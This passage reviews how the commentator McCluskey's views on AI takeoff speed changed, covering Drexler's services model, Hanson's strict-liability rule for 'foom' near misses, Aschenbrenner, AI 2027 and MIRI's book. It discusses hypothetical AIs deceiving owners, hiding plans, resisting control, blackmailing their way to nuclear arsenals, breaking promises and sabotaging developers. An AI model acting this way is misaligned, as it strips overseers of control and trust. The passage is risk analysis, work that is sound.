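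McCluskey was much less sure that services would be as fast and efficient as a unified agent. If people wanted a cure for cancer, Drexler would have them divide the job, with a lot of help from AI, into narrower tasks whose goals they can check. McCluskey guessed that the checking would delay the cure by hours or perhaps months. He thought most people would accept the delay, but he found the example "close enough to be unsettling", because a larger delay could tempt somebody to use an agent instead.

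Drexler also assumes that relatively responsible organizations will develop these services well before anyone else can build equally powerful AI. McCluskey thought this plausible, but called it one of the weakest parts of the analysis. A company like Google might be satisfied with services, whereas a poorly funded startup might gamble on an agent. Drexler estimated that existing supercomputers had about as much raw computing power as a human brain, so McCluskey worried that many kinds of organization could try.

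It was also unclear whether machine learning favours separate components. McCluskey suggested self-driving cars as a test. He expected each car to have more than ten independently trained modules if Drexler was right about modularity, and fewer if Drexler was wrong. He did a quick search but didn't find the answer. Large language models have since provided evidence against Drexler's view, because a single network can translate, write programs and do many other jobs.

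In the review, which doesn't use the word "foom", McCluskey said he thought nobody knew whether an AI that improves itself would progress faster than a set of services that improve one another. He advised AI safety researchers not to pretend otherwise, because calling self-improvement much more powerful might tempt developers to try it, and dismissing it might make people complacent. He suggested watching whether developers have to give their systems broad goals to compete, which would be a clear sign that the risks are high. He was about 50% confident that Drexler's approach, together with normal vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI.

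Even if that works, it may not spread the gains widely, because one company could own all the services. Dividing a system into components makes it less likely that an AI will pursue plans of its own, but the owner can still pursue theirs. Drexler expects "senior human decision makers" to have a service that can do some strategic planning, and McCluskey thought they would probably restrict other people's access to it.

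## How he returned to the question after deep learning

Deep learning surprised McCluskey less than it surprised many people. In *If Anyone Builds It* (2025), he recalled that his 1993 master's thesis on neural networks correctly predicted they would form the foundation for AI. But deep learning gave him better evidence about how long takeoff would last. In 2014 he had to estimate this from distant cases such as the growth modes, whereas from 2023 on he could look at how quickly existing systems were improving. He came to expect a somewhat faster takeoff than before, though still one lasting years.

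### Liability for foom

In his 2023 Overcoming Bias post *Foom Liability*, Hanson proposed a rule making AI owners pay for accidents resembling the early stages of a foom, partly in response to calls for a pause in AGI development. McCluskey replied on 29 June in a post with the same title (2023).

Hanson wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. He described foom as requiring many things to happen. An AI working to improve itself finds an unusually large innovation, which stays secret, helps with a very wide range of tasks and keeps producing gains over many orders of magnitude. The AI becomes an agent and its values change radically, but its owners notice nothing, or do nothing, until it can resist them. Because this scenario is so specific, Hanson reasoned, there should be many near misses for every catastrophe, such as an AI that tries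 to hide its plans and fails. Owners who had to pay heavily for near misses would also take more care to avoid the worst case.

Liability would be strict, meaning that the owner pays however careful he was, as the law already requires of people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers. Anyone at substantial risk of owing damages would have to show that he could pay, usually by buying insurance. The damages would be:

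D = (M + H)·F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and N is how many of these eight conditions contributed to it: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had negligent monitors, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property. Hanson left the values of M (above zero) and F (above one) open for debate.

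Suppose M is $1 million, F is 3 and an accident does $9 million of harm. The AI's owner would owe $10 million if the AI met none of the conditions, $270 million if it met three, and about $65.6 billion if it met all eight. If F were 2, the owner would owe $2.56 billion for all eight, so the choice of F can affect the amount owed far more than the size of the harm does.

The rule depends on near misses being common. If Yudkowsky is right about foom, there may be very few, because an AI could go quickly from harmless to unstoppable, and a clever one would wait to act until it expected to win. Yudkowsky nevertheless said he could see the rule "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

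McCluskey's first reaction was that the proposal amounted to a near-total ban on AGI. After more thought, he supported it as a modest improvement over any likely pause or ban. He wanted the most ambitious AI labs everywhere to carry insurance for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, because he expected whoever had to pay to study the risks more carefully than politicians or industry committees would.

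He guessed that the penalty for a near miss should be around $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. In his example, an AI hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, and people shut it down before it clearly harms anyone innocent. He didn't discuss Hanson's formula, which can produce a similar figure even when H is zero, since $1 million tripled eight times is about $6.6 billion. But Hanson counts only conditions that contributed to *harm*, so a court would first have to accept the attempt itself as a harm.

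McCluskey thought liability would supply only about a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company can compensate anyone for human extinction. This worried him less because he didn't expect a leading lab to train a system that it believed had a 5% chance of killing everyone. He was more afraid of an overconfident lab training a system that he thought had a 5% chance of causing extinction, but that the lab's insurer thought had a 5% chance of causing a minor war. He thought an ordinary financial penalty might stop that lab.

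He was not optimistic about how the rule would work in practice. Assuming an international agreement, he gave a 55% chance to a ban that clever startups evade, 20% to companies pressing ahead regardless, and 10% to a handful of insured companies dominating the field. He gave 5% to a permanent ban and 10% to the result he hoped for, a delay of a year or two with more safety research. He put the chance of an important safety benefit at 5%, which he considered a lot given how precarious things looked. He took no position on foom, writing only that unlicensed AGIs would "foom to whatever extent foom is possible".

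### A modest move towards Yudkowsky

McCluskey changed his estimate of takeoff speed a year later, when he read *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and discussed it in a post of the same name (2024). Aschenbrenner divided AI progress into three parts. Computing power was growing nearly fourfold a year, and better algorithms were doubling what the same computing power could do about every eight months. The third part was "unhobbling", meaning changes that bring out ability a model already has, such as having it reason step by step. He projected that AIs would take over much of AI research by late 2027.

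On this account, the extra labour could speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold. McCluskey found one year of that pace plausible, but he expected later progress to depend much more on computing power. He was fairly uncertain how far smarter AIs would speed up chip production.

If the eight-month doubling time held, a year at ten times the usual pace would bring 15 doublings, enough for the same chips to do the work of about 33,000 times as many. But McCluskey suspected that the trend came partly from a burst of improvements between 2019 and 2022, when researchers suddenly realized how valuable such improvements were, and that returns might already be diminishing.

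McCluskey had been reluctant to use the term "intelligence explosion" because he associated it with Yudkowsky's model, which seemed somewhat wrong to him. He thought Aschenbrenner's version was closer to Hanson's thinking. In that version, the explosion begins when the mental work going into AI research starts to grow at superhuman rates, and no single AI has to do everything a human researcher can. McCluskey found it ironic that an argument in Hanson's style had moved him modestly towards Yudkowsky's prediction of a fast takeoff. But he still didn't accept Yudkowsky's account of the cause, and expected the explosion to follow somewhat predictably from long-running trends.

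If officials can see an intelligence explosion coming, they can try to control it. McCluskey admitted that he had neglected this possibility, probably because he had given too much weight to people on LessWrong who expected a brilliant insight to set off an explosion too fast for governments to respond. He now saw at least a 50% chance that Aschenbrenner was right to expect something like a Manhattan Project for AI. So a predictable takeoff could leave power in very few hands too, if a government took over the leading projects. He raised his probability of an existential catastrophe from 12% to 15%, mainly because a closely fought arms race now looked more likely.

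### Three years and several projects

McCluskey disagreed with the more detailed timetable of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in 2027 and reaches superintelligence in 2028. McCluskey replied in *AI 2027 Thoughts* (2025) that his mean estimate for the time between the two was more like three years. Since mid-2024 he had expected a mildly superhuman programmer around 2029, so his two estimates together point to superintelligence in about 2032.

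Part of his reason was Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it is sped up. If programming takes up 80% of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the other 20% still takes just as long, so the project finishes at most five times as fast. Running experiments, and anything else AI hasn't yet sped up, limits the overall speedup in the same way. The argument gets weaker as AI takes over more of the remaining work, so it supports a delay better than a permanent limit.

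McCluskey also objected to a moment in the story when an AI called Agent-4 finally understands its own cognition and "entirely new vistas" open up. He expected AIs to understand themselves only partly for a long time. If so, self-improvement would bring many moderate gains over that time, and people would have more chances to notice them.

His other main disagreement was about locality. In *AI 2027*, only two projects are close enough to the front to matter, and every other project is at least three months behind. McCluskey gave this a 20% chance and expected three to six projects to matter. He wasn't sure that a project three months behind would be irrelevant, so he asked how large an advantage Cortés had over the Aztecs, or *Homo sapiens* over Neanderthals. He saw little evidence in these cases that differences in intelligence mattered most, and thought accumulated knowledge was likely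 more important, which is close to Hanson's view of ability. But he also warned against trusting intuitions about three months, because technological change has sped up so much since those conquests.

### Whether the case for doom still assumes foom

In *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), McCluskey discussed an introduction to AI risk in which people at MIRI wrote that systems with human-level generality were likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. He agreed for weak meanings of "likely" or "quickly", but thought they were hinting that this was nearly inevitable, which he didn't accept.

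McCluskey imagined an AI roughly as capable as Elon Musk, which would have better evidence than MIRI has today about the goals of a smarter successor. If it concluded the successor was dangerous, it might warn or even sabotage the developers instead of helping them. Even an AI that didn't care about humans might do this, because the successor could threaten its goals too. He was also about 85% confident that, before any AI could conquer the world, some AI would be able to convince most voters that AI was a bigger concern than nuclear weapons.

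On this view, the speed of takeoff is partly a choice, a point neither debater emphasized in 2008. The argument depends on a pause near human level long enough for developers to hear a warning and act on it, and companies racing one another might ignore the warning. McCluskey guessed that MIRI gave much higher odds than he did to a large leap in ability that would produce a world-conquering AI before anyone had defences ready.

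A month later, in *IABIED*, he traced this kind of disagreement to what he called the "MIRI paradigm". When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued about AI risk, they used to assume a pretty sudden foom. They also described an AI's values as a utility function, a single consistent scale on which it ranks every outcome. McCluskey thinks that in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they try to adopt a much broader outlook, closer to that of mainstream AI researchers, but keep sounding as if they were still thinking within the MIRI paradigm.

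The assumptions that foom will be sudden and that an AI will have something like a utility function support each other. McCluskey accepted that there are strong arguments that an AI would adopt something like a utility function as it approached godlike rationality. But he expected AIs in the most dangerous period to have messier values, with conflicting goals. That period would be very short in a sudden foom, but it would matter most if takeoff lasted several years.

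Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their arguments depend on a fast takeoff, and they have a reasonable case. If nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals, and AI eventually becomes more capable than all of humanity, then people may lose control whether the rise takes ten days or ten years. A slow rise might even make things worse by giving people time to become dependent on AI.

McCluskey answered that speed still strongly affects how plausible the argument is. An AI that gained godlike powers within days of reaching human level would almost certainly be able to conquer humanity. If AI took a decade to get from human level to being clearly but not dramatically smarter than any person at every task, he thought conquest was unlikely. He thought the book treated "smarter than any human" and "smarter than humanity collectively" as interchangeable. He expected that by the time a superintelligence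 exists, humanity will have built defences with AIs that are already smarter than any one person, and that it will be a close call whether those defences improve fast enough.

This reply is good only if the defenders can trust their own AIs. Developers may train attacking and defending AIs by similar methods, which could give both the same faults. McCluskey was also mildly pessimistic about AIs keeping their deals with humans, and said the book had convinced him he had been thoughtlessly overconfident about this. He thought betrayal was pretty likely after a foom, which would probably give one AI a decisive advantage, but rather unlikely after a fairly slow takeoff in which each AI has to trade with many others. He expected takeoff to be fast enough to worry him, but had trouble respecting anyone who was more than 80% confident that AIs would break their promises.

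His largest numerical difference with MIRI was over "fire alarms", his term for incidents frightening enough to change policy. He saw a better than 50% chance that one would significantly alter AI policy, but said his estimate would be around 5% if he believed in MIRI's version of foom. The dispute over takeoff therefore accounts for much of the gap between his moderate pessimism and MIRI's near-certainty. He thought the book would end up looking overconfident, but not foolish.

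### Growth and speed in 2026

McCluskey still used Hanson's growth modes in 2026, when he named them as one of his models in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*. He had taken part in a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) survey on the economic effects of AI. Among the survey's superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, he gave the highest chance, 49%, that AI would surpass humans at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030. His median forecast for US economic growth from 2030 to 2050 was 32% a year, while the other superforecasters and the economists had medians of 2.5% for the late 2040s.

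Growth of 32% a year doubles an economy about every two and a half years and multiplies it roughly 260 times in two decades. That is still far slower than a new growth mode as Hanson describes it, in which the economy doubles in weeks or months. Even at 85% a year, McCluskey's optimistic (90th percentile) figure, doubling takes more than a year. His forecast is an average over a period in which he expected growth to accelerate, so growth in the last years could be considerably faster. He thought the rate at which factories can build robots was a likely limit, which is similar to his old point about slow experiments.

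That July, in *Plan A, by AI-2040*, he was about 70% confident that a proposed international slowdown would leave many roughly equal AIs. He also questioned whether the speed of an intelligence explosion is a major cause of risk. The researcher Tom Davidson had warned that if countries kept adding chips during a slowdown and the agreement then collapsed, the explosion would be faster and more dangerous. McCluskey replied that by then people would know more about how to give AIs safe goals, which would tend to lower the risk.

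This is in some tension with the importance he had given to speed nine months earlier. Both claims can be true if a faster takeoff is worse, other things being equal, but a later one starts with better knowledge. Which effect is larger depends on how much safety research the delay allows, which he left uncertain.

### Two other readings of the debate

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn assessed the predictions from the 2008 debate that could already be checked. Yudkowsky did better on some points, such as expecting AI to arrive before ems, and Hanson on others, including how readily one AI project benefits from another's progress. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson probably did a little better overall, though weighting the predictions differently could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. McCluskey takes a similar view of how progress spreads, and he too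 thinks Hanson was badly wrong about how far off human-level AI was. These results can't settle whether foom will happen, because Yudkowsky predicted it for a stage that AI had not reached.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, relies on that gap in *Foom & Doom 1*, his 2025 defence of a sudden takeoff. He expects researchers to find the simple core of intelligence in a more brain-like kind of AI, not in language models. After that, he thinks, it will take very little further work to turn a system that looks unimportant into one far beyond human ability. The jump could be sharp even without recursive self-improvement, in which case it wouldn't strictly be a foom.

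If Byrnes is right, McCluskey's trend lines and his count of leading projects are about the wrong technology. McCluskey's 2024 post partly allows for this, since he accepted that language models might start the intelligence explosion even if superintelligence itself is not a language model. In that case, millions of AIs capable of doing research would already exist when the new kind of AI arrived, and several companies might find it at about the same time. Byrnes's scenario is most threatening if language models stall before they can contribute much to research.
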